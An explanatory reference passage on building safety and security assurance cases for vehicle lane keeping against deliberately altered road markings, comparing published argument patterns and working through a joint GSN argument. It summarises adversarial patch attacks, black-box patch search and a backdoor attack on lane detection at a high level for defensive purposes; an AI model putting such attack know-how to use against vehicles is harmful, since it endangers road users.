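Mohamad, Jolak and colleagues (2023), in *CASCADE*, present a way to build the security case that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. It starts from a list of assets and works down in blocks, which Mohamad describes in his thesis. The last column shows how an analyst might fill them in for the altered marking:

| Block | What it contains | Possible entry for lane keeping |
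|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The main security claim, with its context and assumptions | Lane keeping is acceptably secure |
| Generic sub-case | Company rules and processes that apply to many products | Every threat analysis treats perception outputs as assets |
| White-hat block | The assets, and a security goal for each property worth protecting | The perceived lane keeps its integrity |
| Black-hat block | Claims that rule out threat scenarios and attack paths | No altered marking can pull the perceived lane away from the real one |
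| Resolver block | Claims about accepting, mitigating or transferring each risk, and the resulting requirements | Lane keeping compares the perceived lane with a map |
| Evidence block | Test reports and other supporting documents | Results of test drives over altered markings |
| Case quality assurance | Claims that each level is complete and the evidence trustworthy | The list of assets is complete |

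If the list of assets omits the perceived lane, the security case loses its branch about the marking but can still look finished. A reviewer might catch the omission by challenging the claim that the list is complete. But reviewers judge completeness within the stated context, so they would accept the shorter list if that context covered only data that someone could tamper with. A company rule in the generic sub-case would be a more lasting remedy, because every product's security case could reuse it.

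The black-hat block also needs careful wording. For a forged braking request, the manufacturer can claim that an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid message. For an altered road marking, it can claim only that the paint will not mislead the car, since it cannot rule out that someone will paint the road. The security team's usual evidence does not support such a claim, so the engineers who developed the lane detection would have to supply test results. Mohamad notes that if nobody can find evidence for a claim, either the argument needs more detail or the product needs to change. OpenPilot would have needed to change, because the simulated road patch nearly always misled it.

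There is some evidence that CASCADE fits industrial practice, but it comes from only one expert at one vehicle maker. A cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks reviewed CASCADE using the headlamp example from ISO/SAE 21434, and the company's security activities matched CASCADE's blocks well. When two researchers independently mapped the standard's requirements to CASCADE, they agreed on 71% before settling their differences. Analysts may well differ more over an attack that the standard does not mention.

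Automation would probably not find the missing branch either. Mohamad et al. trained a classifier to identify security requirements in specifications and regulations for use in security arguments. The classifier found half of the security requirements in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Even a perfect classifier might skip a requirement to detect lane lines correctly, because it sounds like a safety requirement rather than a security one.

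### Linking a safety goal to a security goal

*Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) uses separate arguments for safety and security and adds a module for the connection between them. The patterns are in GSN, and one example of a top-level safety goal is that a lane-keeping assistant is acceptably safe.

The top-level goal is that the system fulfils all its quality attributes, such as safety and cybersecurity. Each attribute has its own module, which can include goals for risk analysis, management, operation and maintenance, and independent checks such as reviews. The risk analysis leads to requirements. For each requirement, the argument must show that engineers refined it into more detailed requirements, implemented it correctly and verified the result. The same argument repeats at each level, from the complete function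 down to individual hardware and software.

The interplay module sits beside the safety and security modules. It has to show that someone manages the interplay and that the teams have found the dependencies between attributes and added them to the requirements. A dependency appears in the argument as an *away goal*, a GSN node that repeats a goal from another module and points to its support. An "in context of" arrow shows that meeting one goal depends on meeting the other.

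In the case study, a highway autopilot finds its position by satellite navigation. The safety goal is that automated driving can start only on roads certified for it. A linked security goal requires protection against spoofing, so that a false position cannot defeat the safety goal. An attacker who spoofs the position by broadcasting false satellite signals needs no access to the car's electronics, and neither does one who alters a road marking.

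A version for lane keeping could pair two goals:

- **Safety:** the car does not leave its lane unless the driver steers it out.
- **Security:** deliberately altered markings do not make the car leave its lane.

The altered marking would first appear in the argument under the security goal, which the interplay module would connect to the safety goal. The teams would then refine both goals down to the lane-detection software, where perception engineers would have to verify the result.

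However, this link requires both a security goal and a safety goal. If the TARA found no threat scenario involving the road, the security module has no corresponding goal to link to the safety goal. Warg and Skoglund require evidence that the teams looked for dependencies, but do not specify a method.

The case study also used ISO 26262 as its only safety standard, so it had no place for functional insufficiencies. A manufacturer could add SOTIF as a third attribute, because the structure allows any number of them. With *n* attributes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so adding a third raises the number from one to three. The paper warns that interplay arguments can become unwieldy. For an altered marking, the SOTIF and security pair most needs checking, since each team may have left the attack to the other.

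Many car makers buy their lane-detection software. A supplier may develop a component before it has a customer and base its assurance case on an assumed use. The patterns then require a *contract*, a separate argument that the component also meets the requirements of the actual car. If the supplier assumed that all road markings were genuine, the car maker should discover the mismatch at this stage, provided the supplier wrote the assumption down.

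### Reading a safety case as an attacker would

Analysts can instead start with a finished safety case and look for claims that an attacker could make false. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) does this for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device delivers its service properly in use. Lower claims cover its condition now and in the future, its configuration, its users' training, the supply chain and the design.

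They observe that an attacker leaves the list of hazards unchanged but may alter the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident. Applied to lane keeping, their changes would bring the altered marking into at least three parts of the case:

- The description of the environment, which safety cases often leave implicit, would include an explicit threat model. It would have to state that strangers can reach the road.
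- The original claim about the future covers benign events, such as component failures. A parallel claim would say that the car also detects and responds to malicious events, including altered markings.
- The claim that engineers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards would have to cover the network's sensitivity to stains.

None of these steps requires anyone to list the perceived lane as an asset. The argument also includes a claim that the system does not leak information useful to an attacker. Preventing such leaks could slow down an attacker who has to study the lane software before designing a patch, but it would not help protect OpenPilot, whose code is public.

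The TIGARS project applied the approach to a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which analysts examine each data flow between components, using guide words to imagine how it could go wrong. The TIGARS team added malicious acts to the possible causes. It assumed that attackers would be experts, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

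One published entry lists two causes of a missing camera image, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens, and both lead to the same hazard, an unnecessary emergency stop. An altered marking could be listed alongside a worn one in the same way, as a second cause of a wrong lane position. The team's recommended checks would not reveal the alteration, because they test whether the camera feed is working and whether the image is of good quality, and both can be true when the line itself is misleading.

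The study covered only the interfaces around the machine-learning components. Those interfaces would be the right place to look for this attack on lane keeping, but the team called its security work on the cart preliminary, and the cart had no lane-keeping function.

Bandur, Lawford and colleagues give the most explicit procedure in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*. They take the safety case for a fast-food coffee cup and mark every node that is "not valid in the face of malicious intent". The marked nodes include the assumption that the cup contains no toxic material and a group of claims that the cups are in safe storage, which protects them from damp but not from a poisoner.

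Here is the same step for a small, invented safety case for lane keeping:

| Node | Still valid if someone alters the marking? | New evidence and who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the lines on the road show the real lane | No | None, because the manufacturer does not control the road |
| Claim: the network finds the lane in a representative set of road images | No, because the attacker chooses a marking outside that set | Tests on optimised markings, from the perception and security teams |
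| Claim: the steering follows the lane that the network finds | Yes, so it takes the car out of the real lane | None needed from the steering team |
| Claim: the driver takes over in time | Doubtful: the simulated road patches usually took effect before an attentive driver would react | Trials with drivers who do not expect the attack, from human-factors specialists |
| Claim: monitoring in service finds misleading markings | Doubtful, because the attacker can remove the marking | Stored camera images, from the team that monitors cars in service |

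The top claim, that the car stays in its lane on marked roads, now rests mainly on the steering claim, which cannot support it alone.

Bandur and colleagues repair the coffee-cup argument with a restricted storeroom, vetted staff and checks for tampering. A car maker cannot control a public road in this way, so it would have to replace the assumption about the lines with a claim about how the car responds to false ones.

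Bandur and colleagues advise against adding security claims beside the safety claims, because this duplicates parts of the argument and makes conflicts harder to see. They prefer to rewrite each claim to cover both accidents and malice. Lane keeping could have a single claim that the car responds safely to misleading markings, whether accidental or deliberate. This would suit an attack that resembles a tyre mark, but a team could appear to satisfy the claim with tests on tyre marks alone. Bandur and colleagues reject the view that protection against accidents is enough, since a lid that stops accidental spills can still fail if someone has secretly damaged it.

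They also do not apply their method to parts of the argument that only describe a safety process, such as a safety-only hazard analysis. A SOTIF analysis that excluded all deliberate acts would be such a part, so an analyst could leave it unmarked even though it left out the attack. Another of their patterns, in which an independent team looks for hazards that the original team missed, could help.

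### Random disturbances and chosen ones

A safety case for lane keeping also needs an argument about the trained network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates of this kind for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Their sensor template supports the claim that a trained component recognises objects as required. One branch uses evidence from real and simulated trials, and the other uses evidence about the choice of algorithm, the software tools, the data and the training process.

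The templates use two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. The altered marking could supply both. A test in which a marking misled the network would rebut the claim that the network finds lanes reliably. Pointing out that all the trials used ordinary roads would undercut their support for that claim, even if no test had failed.

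In the sensor template, the only defeater that clearly implies an attacker is poisoned training data, and the summary of defeaters and mitigations leaves it out. Three others come close to the altered marking:

- **Insufficient stability.** The suggested mitigations include adding noise to the input, but random noise is a weak substitute for a pattern that an attacker has optimised.
- **Untested edge cases.** Here the template suggests injecting faults based on known incidents. This would catch a published attack, such as Tencent's stickers, but not a new pattern.
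- **Irrelevant features that dominate the algorithm.** This describes a network that treats a stain as a lane line, whoever made the stain.

Under the template, evidence from trials and development can be combined into an estimate of the failure rate. That estimate would be of little use for assessing an attack. If a lane keeper handles *n* randomly chosen markings without an error, a common rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 30,000 markings, that limit is one in 10,000. But the rule assumes that future markings come from the same population as those in the trials, and an attacker deliberately picks one that does not.

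The defeater for simulated trials is that the simulation may not be realistic enough. In the laboratory, the TIGARS team put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the golf cart, and the vision software often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. This problem had not appeared in the simulator. Evidence about altered markings should therefore include tests with paint or stickers on a real surface.

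The newest patterns are for driving systems that combine vision, language and action, so that a passenger can tell the car what to do. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides one pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones, and applies both to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The rejection pattern could cover a malicious passenger, because an instruction to reverse into a pedestrian is dangerous whatever the passenger intends. But the paper leaves hostile wording and inconsistencies in perception to future work.

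An altered road marking would fall under the safety case's goal that SimLingo properly processes information from its camera. The two new patterns develop only the goals about instructions, so they contain no argument for this one. A roadside "Proceed" sign is harder to classify, because it is an instruction that arrives through the camera, and the patterns concern instructions from the user.

Yu and colleagues cite the coffee-cup paper, whose marking step would work well on their own case. They state in one context node that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, but an attacker would not. In another, they state that SimLingo's sensor is a camera, so a claim that the car checks the lane against a second sensor would have no support.

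### Who would supply the evidence

In most of these patterns, an analyst can find a place for the altered marking, but usually only after deciding to look for one:

| Pattern | Starting point | Where the altered marking enters | What is left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE (Mohamad and colleagues) | Assets | White-hat block, if the perceived lane is on the list | Deciding that the perceived lane is an asset |
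| Linked concerns (Warg and Skoglund) | Goals for each quality attribute | A security goal linked to a safety goal | Writing the security goal if the TARA found no threat |
| Security-informed safety, 2013 (Bloomfield and colleagues) | An existing safety case | Threat model, malicious events and vulnerabilities | Testing the network against chosen markings |
| TIGARS hazard study, 2020 (Bloomfield and colleagues) | Data flows in the vehicle | A malicious cause beside an accidental one | Checks for a clear but misleading image |
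| Sensor template, 2021 (Bloomfield and colleagues) | A claim about a trained component | A new defeater | Searching for markings that an attacker would choose |
| Marked-up safety case (Bandur and colleagues) | A finished safety case | Every claim or assumption that malice makes invalid | Re-examining a hazard analysis that excluded deliberate acts |
| Vision-language-action patterns (Yu and colleagues) | Driving functions and user instructions | The goal for processing camera images | The whole argument below that goal |

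The safety-first methods of 2013 and of Bandur and colleagues are the most likely to reveal the road marking, because almost any safety case for lane keeping will contain a claim or an assumption about lane lines. CASCADE is more useful afterwards, because it takes the analyst from a threat to a treatment and then to evidence. A manufacturer could use an annotated safety case to find missing assets and add them to CASCADE's white-hat block.

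None of the patterns specifies who should do the tests, although two of the papers come close. In the 2013 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest matching claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them, and drawing the boundaries between organisations on the diagram. For the altered marking, such a diagram might show that the car maker's security team is responsible for a claim but only the lane-detection supplier could have the evidence for it. Bandur and colleagues propose supporting claims about a system with arguments about the product, the process and the people. The argument about people requires those who do the analysis to be qualified for it. A penetration tester who has never trained a neural network might not be qualified to test lane detection, and neither might a perception engineer who has never thought about attackers.

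The ordinary handling of security evidence leaves a similar gap. Mohamad's thesis includes a study of six cases from three safety-critical fields, which found that companies mostly manage such evidence within individual teams and lack a framework for the whole organisation. It lists the roles involved:

- Developers and security officers create the evidence.
- Security officers and legal teams collect it.
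- Product owners and risk owners own it.

The list has no separate role for safety engineers. A SOTIF team's report on misleading markings might therefore never reach the security case, even if it contained the right tests. Mohamad also found that companies often do not treat the security documents they produce during development as evidence.

Suppliers may want to keep parts of their argument confidential, which complicates this further. Mohamad suggests that a supplier could provide such a part as a black box with information about its contents. For an altered marking, that information would need to include which markings the supplier tested and how it chose them. If the supplier stated only that the lane detection had passed its robustness tests, the car maker would not know whether anyone had tried to fool it.

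The evidence can also go out of date without any change on the road. In TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network got 784 cases wrong that it had got right before. If lane-detection networks behave similarly, an update that improves them overall could make a car vulnerable to an altered marking that previously had no effect on it. Whoever owns the evidence would have to repeat the tests on altered markings after every retraining.

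## A worked joint argument for an attack through the environment

The published patterns can accommodate a claim about an altered marking, but none of them assigns the tests to anyone. Safety and security engineers could decide who runs the tests by writing one argument together. The fragment below is this reference's own example of such an argument for a lane-keeping system. No manufacturer has used it, and the numbers in its examples are assumptions unless they come from a source.

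### Dividing the claim by effect

The top claim is that lane keeping poses no unreasonable risk when someone deliberately alters the road markings. Dividing this claim by cause, with separate branches for paint, stickers and projected light, would never produce a complete list. It would also put a tyre mark and a painted copy of it in different branches, although the car responds to both the same way. Dividing by asset would reopen the dispute over whether a wrongly perceived lane has lost its integrity.

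The possible effects on the perceived lane are much easier to list. The car can perceive a lane where there is none (a false lane), perceive none where there is one (a missing lane), or perceive a real lane further from its true position than some tolerance (a shifted lane). In any other case the car's perception is right, so the list is complete by construction.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, divide a safety case for perception in a similar way. Their branches are patterns of misperception that would cause a crash in a given driving situation. One example is an object detector that misses something within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. The definition does not include the cause of the misses, so a pattern can cover both wear and sabotage.

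| Node | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | Lane keeping poses no unreasonable risk when someone deliberately alters the road markings |
| 2 | Context | The car has a front camera, a stored lane map and a supervising driver, and uses lane keeping only on roads with painted lines |
| 3 | Context | The attacker can study the same car model in full and lay a printed patch up to 36 metres long, but does not touch the target car |
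| 4 | Strategy | Argue over the three effects on the perceived lane |
| 5 | Claim | False lane: the car does not follow it into traffic or off the road |
| 6 | Claim | Missing lane: the car holds a safe course until the driver steers |
| 7 | Claim | Shifted lane: the car stays in the real lane until the driver steers |
| 8 | Joining claim | The alterations that engineers tested for nodes 5 to 7 cover everything the attacker in node 3 could do. Owner: the chief engineer for lane keeping, identified by name |
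| 9 | Claim | The test results apply to the software now running in customers' cars |
| 10 | Assumption | Nobody falsifies the car's position or its map at the same time |

Each of the three effects needs evidence from both teams:

| Effect | By accident | On purpose | Safety evidence | Security evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False lane | A tyre mark resembles a line | Stickers continue a line across an intersection | Which marks the network takes for lines; whether the car checks for oncoming traffic before following one; how soon a driver steers back | The smallest set of stickers that a deliberate search finds; feasibility for someone who copies it; reports of cars crossing the centre line at one place |
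| Missing lane | Paint fades, or a wet road reflects the sun | Someone paints over a line | How faint a line the camera can find; how long the car can hold its course without one; how soon a driver takes over | How much of a line the attacker must cover; feasibility of doing so unnoticed; reports of lane keeping switching off at one place |
| Shifted lane | A road repair leaves a misleading edge | A printed patch bends the perceived lane | How large a shift the car can detect; what it does then; how soon a driver steers back | The largest shift that a search finds; feasibility of laying the patch; reports of cars drifting at one place |

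The same tests of the camera, the fallback and the driver cover both a tyre mark and a sticker. The security column adds what an attacker could achieve.

The manufacturer can't easily avoid the work by declaring patched roads unsuitable for lane keeping. Sato and colleagues found that none of the popular systems they checked listed roads with such dirty patches as a condition the system does not handle.

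Node 7, on the shifted lane, shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. The car stays in its lane only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>driver</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>exit</sub>.

The terms are the time the car takes to detect the problem and warn the driver, the driver's reaction time, and the time the drifting car takes to leave its lane. Suppose the car detects the problem and warns the driver within 0.5 seconds, and the driver needs the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues assume. The car then has to stay in its lane for three seconds. On a highway, with 0.735 metres to spare, it can drift sideways at an average of at most about 0.25 metres per second. On a local road, with 0.285 metres to spare, the limit is just under 0.1 metres per second.

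Safety engineers can measure the first two times on a test track. The third depends on how quickly an attacker can make the car drift, and the road patch took the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver's reaction therefore cannot support node 7 on its own, and the car itself must be able to avoid following the shifted lane.

### The joining claim and its owner

Safety engineers would normally choose test markings from what they see on roads, while security engineers describe what an attacker could do. Node 8 is the claim that the test markings match the security engineers' description. In CAE terms it is a *side claim*, which justifies a step in an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side claims for conciseness, but that a real case would have to state and justify them. Omitting node 8 would remove the only claim that neither team would make by itself.

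The owner needs the authority to delay a release and to direct both teams' work on lane keeping. The head of security could not order more track tests, and the head of SOTIF could not change the attacker model, so the chief engineer is the owner in this example.

The owner would keep a list of everything the attacker can vary, such as the patch's length, position and pattern and the time of day, with the range that engineers tested for each. If the attacker's range is wider, the owner has to either extend the tests or justify the gap. The owner would review the list after a newly published attack, a retrained network or a cluster of field reports.

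### Why mileage cannot support the security branch

Car makers like to cite the distance their systems have driven safely. Let *x* be a stretch of road as the camera sees it, and let *L*(*x*) be the expected harm when the car drives along it. Driving on ordinary roads estimates the average,

E[*L*(*x*)] = Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often each scene occurs. An attacker looks for the maximum of *L*(*x*) over *A*, the set of alterations within reach. The frequency *p*(*x*) does not appear in that maximum, so driving more miles to estimate the average better says almost nothing about it.

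Salay and colleagues' argument has the same limit if someone applies it to sabotage. Their top claim bounds the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by misperception. Lower down, they separate how often each condition occurs from how often the system misperceives under it. In simplified form,

P(misperception) = Σ P(misperception | *c*) · P(*c*), summed over conditions *c*.

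P(*c*) is zero for a patch that nobody has laid, so the sum would not change even if the network failed on that patch every time. Once somebody lays the patch, P(*c*) becomes 1 on that road.

Suppose a fleet encounters a million marking segments a day and responds harmfully to one in ten million. That gives 0.1 harmful events a day, or one every ten days. Now suppose an attacker lays one patch that works 60% of the time on a road that 5,000 of these cars use daily. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 = 3,000 harmful events a day, 30,000 times as many. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the earlier mileage figure, even though that figure was correct.

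The real number of crashes would be smaller, because some drivers would recover and a serious crash would close the road. But 125 events would occur every hour, more than the fleet would have in three years of ordinary driving. How quickly the manufacturer notices therefore matters a great deal, which is why field monitoring belongs in the security branch.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in a safety case. These are measurements that show when a claim might be false. For node 7, an indicator could count how often cars disagree with their map at the same spot. In the example, a car reaches the patch every 17 seconds on average, so five cars would have been fooled after about two and a half minutes. The manufacturer could then switch off lane keeping on that road, a much milder response than grounding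 the fleet, which Wagner and Carlan mention as a possibility.

This kind of monitoring depends on prompt reports from cars and an accurate map. It also does little against an attacker who waits for a particular victim and removes the patch afterwards.

An average can mislead even when the hazards are accidental. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested seven lane detectors on simulated tyre marks, repairs, shadows, reflections and traffic that hid the lines. Accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points on average, but by 2.51 at the mildest of five severity levels and 19.07 at the worst. The detector with the highest average accuracy in clean scenes was also among the most accurate under illusions, so accuracy in clean scenes is some guide to how a detector will handle accidental marks, though a much weaker guide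 to how it will handle marks optimised against it.

### First defeater: the attacker adapts

Suppose the engineers replace mileage with a deliberate search for harmful markings. A reader could attach a defeater to node 8: the attacker will look where the engineers did not. A search can only ever show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst example found. To show that it is no worse than some limit, the manufacturer needs a proof. The true value lies between the two:

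worst harm found ≤ max *L*(*x*) over *A* ≤ proven limit.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences using 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it, although defences with complex or randomised models held up relatively well. They also found that how well the detector still found the attacked object was a better measure of protection than how accurately the defence located the patch. A lane-keeping test should likewise measure where the car goes, because the car may still follow a patch that the defence has located.

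The attacker may not need access to the network's internals either. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that uses only a detector's output scores. It chooses promising places for a patch, adjusts the pattern by trial and error, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

A manufacturer has some advantages over attackers. Its engineers have the full network, can try patterns in simulation without printing them, and can search for as long as they like before release. The attacker in node 3 already has full knowledge, so a search with that knowledge is a fair test. But attackers can keep searching for the whole life of the car, and only one of them has to succeed.

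### What robustness tests can support

Public benchmarks are more useful for the safety branch than for this search. In closed-loop simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that a driving model called LMDrive met their drift criterion in 77.5% of cases with misleading scenes and 11.25% without. They also ran two model vehicles on a miniature road. A camera-guided one completed 80% of its runs under normal conditions and 22.5% with illusions, though it travelled at only 0.2 metres per second. These results are evidence about detection limits, but the study excluded adversarial attacks on lane detection.

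*Safety2Drive* (2025) does include attacks, but it tests object detection with patches and camouflage, and its lane detector only with digital changes to the image. A manufacturer that passed both benchmarks would still have no result for a printed patch on the road.

Tests of whole vehicles are rarer still. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, began with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers that were highly relevant to attacks on the complete system. Because fooling a network does not always make the vehicle fail, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* calls for tests on real hardware in which the car's response affects what it sees next. For node 8, the owner should therefore accept a simulated search as a way to find bad patterns, then ask for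 the worst of them to be tested on a track.

### What certified defences can support

A certified defence supplies the missing upper limit by proving that no patch of a stated size and shape, whatever its pattern, can change the result for a given image. The advantage, according to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), is that future adaptive attacks cannot break this guarantee.

One common method hides parts of the image behind blank masks. The set of masks is large enough that, wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely. Suppose a classifier *f* gives the correct label *y* for a clean image *x* under every pair of masks:

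*f*(*x* ⊙ *M*<sub>1</sub> ⊙ *M*<sub>2</sub>) = *y* for all *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>,

where ⊙ means applying a mask. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that covers it brings back the label *y*, and *y* stays the same under every second mask. A mask in the wrong place may leave a false label, but that label changes when the second mask covers the patch, so the defence rejects it.

On the road, the camera never sees the clean image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, show that earlier masking defences could restore the right label for an image that already contained a harmful patch, but could not certify that they had done so. MRCert can, by using up to four masks at a time. These are the results on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with an earlier method called PatchCURE:

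| Share of images with a correct, certified label | PatchCURE | MRCert |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, patch size 0.5% of the image | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Clean image, patch size 2% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| Image with a harmful patch already in it, 0.5% | 0% | 35.1% |
| Image with a harmful patch already in it, 2% | 0% | 24.8% |

This is real progress, but a road patch is far outside its range. For a widescreen camera with a 50-degree field of view, mounted 1.2 metres above a flat road, a patch 5.4 metres wide that starts 7 metres ahead and runs for 36 metres fills about 13% of the picture. Lane software usually crops the image to the road, which makes the patch's share larger. A mask that hides this patch also hides the lane, whereas a mask over a small sticker can leave most of a stop sign visible.

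Processing speed is another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours on one graphics card to process the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 45 mph travels nearly 50 metres in that time, which is more than the length of the patch.

A lane detector also has to locate a line, which is harder to certify than a single label. Many lane detectors use semantic segmentation, sorting the image's pixels into lane and background. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the robustness of segmentation less than that of classification. *CertMask* (2025), a faster masking defence, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and lane keeping involves both.

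A guaranteed warning would be enough for node 7 if the car had a safe response to it. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide such a guarantee for the images covered, where the system detects every harmful patch of the stated size. But *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that such methods often resort to their fallback. A driver who keeps getting warnings on good roads may switch lane keeping off.

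For now, a certificate might support a claim about small stickers on signs. The evidence for node 8 has to come from searches, and the node's owner should record that the upper limit is missing.

### Second defeater: the sensors fail together

If nobody can prove that the camera resists the patch, the manufacturer can check the camera's lane against another source. The benefit depends on a conditional probability:

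P(harm) = P(camera fooled) · P(check misses it | camera fooled).

If the check misses 1% of the shifted lanes in the example, the 3,000 daily events fall to 30. If the same patch also misleads the check, causing it to miss 90%, 2,700 events remain. The check's measured reliability on ordinary roads would not show which case applies.

The Camry's lane departure warning failed in this way because it used the same lane detection as the steering. Node 2 specifies a stored map because the roadside attacks in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* can corrupt a map that the car builds while driving.

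A stored map helps only if the car's estimated position is accurate. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses the comparison in the opposite direction, to detect a false satellite position. Its method calculates the car's distance from the lane line twice, once from the camera and once from the car's estimated position on a precise map. If the results disagree, something is wrong, but two sources aren't enough to determine whether the camera or the position is at fault. Trusting the map automatically would be unsafe, so the better response is to limit the steering and alert the driver.

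An attacker could also try to make both sources wrong by the same amount. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses lane detection to catch false positions. It excludes simultaneous attacks on lane detection and localization because no such attack existed and one would not be easy. Node 10 relies on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a vandal with a printer, but the security team should review it regularly because nothing in the car would show that it had become false.

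Ordinary errors in the car's position and in lane detection also limit the check. Suppose the combined error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. On a local road, an alarm set at the full 0.285-metre margin would go off in about one harmless comparison in 230. A million segments a day, with one comparison each, would produce more than 4,000 false alarms daily. At the highway margin of 0.735 metres there would be practically none. The cross-check therefore supports node 7 much better on highways, and the manufacturer might restrict node 2 to highways.

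### Third defeater: an update voids the tests

Node 9 is the claim that the results apply to the software in customers' cars, and each retrained network puts that claim in doubt. The car maker may not control the retraining. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that outside suppliers can update a model on which a product depends, so the product's owner cannot assume that the assured version will stay unchanged. They are writing about large language models, but a supplier of lane-detection software could create the same problem unless the contract prevents it.

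Engineers have to repeat the search for harmful patches on each new version of the network, because trying only the patches from the last search is too easy a test. They optimised those patches against the old network, and patterns often fail on a network they were not made for, as the stickers did on most of the production cars in Wang and colleagues' tests. The new version could pass every old test and still be just as vulnerable to a new pattern. Most of the repeated search needs computers and recorded drives, not a closed road.

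Retraining can also introduce a weakness that a search for stains would miss, such as the response to traffic cones that poisoned training data produces in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered that attack's success rate only from 57% to between 45% and 49%. Node 9 therefore needs evidence of where the new training data came from, as well as new tests.

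Wagner and Carlan propose a *live* safety case, which links each claim to the files and results that support it. When a file changes, software flags the claims that depend on it. The owner of node 8 would then know that the results are out of date, but someone would still have to decide whether the car may continue to use lane keeping until new results arrive.

### Would two separate processes do as well?

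Most manufacturers already have a safety process and a security process, and could reasonably ask why a written handover between the two would not be enough.

Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite (2021), in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, argue for a cybersecurity case separate from the safety case because attacks can also cause fraud, loss of privacy and the failure of functions unrelated to safety. They add that the threats come from human ingenuity and keep evolving, so the work has to continue after launch. A safety case for lane keeping would be poorly suited to covering all of this. For a forged steering message, a hand-over between teams works well. The safety team states what the steering must never do, and the security team protects the messages.

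The road patch is harder for the security team to hand over to the SOTIF team. Suppose the security team writes that an attacker could lay a patch 12 metres long, and the SOTIF team tests white lines painted over that length. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, straight lines of that length rarely worked, while optimised stains usually did. Both teams would have followed the document, but the manufacturer would have recorded the lower success rate.

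Design changes cause a similar problem. Suppose the map check on a local road raises an alarm at a difference of 0.2 metres. With the errors assumed above, it gives a false alarm in about 4.6% of comparisons. A safety engineer could sensibly raise the threshold to 0.3 metres, which cuts the rate to 0.27%. But the car leaves its lane after drifting 0.285 metres, so a patch could now push it over the line without setting off the alarm. A security team that had received the original threshold in a hand-over would have no reason to revisit its analysis.

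A better hand-over document could avoid both mistakes. It would have to specify how the SOTIF team chooses its test patterns, require design changes to be reported back to the security team, and name one person to confirm that the tests still cover the attacker. A manufacturer with such a document would already have the content of nodes 3, 8 and 9, and would gain little by merging the rest of its two processes. It could keep both assurance cases and have each refer to this one fragment through GSN's away goals. Without the named person, the patch could still go untested even if both sets of documents were complete.
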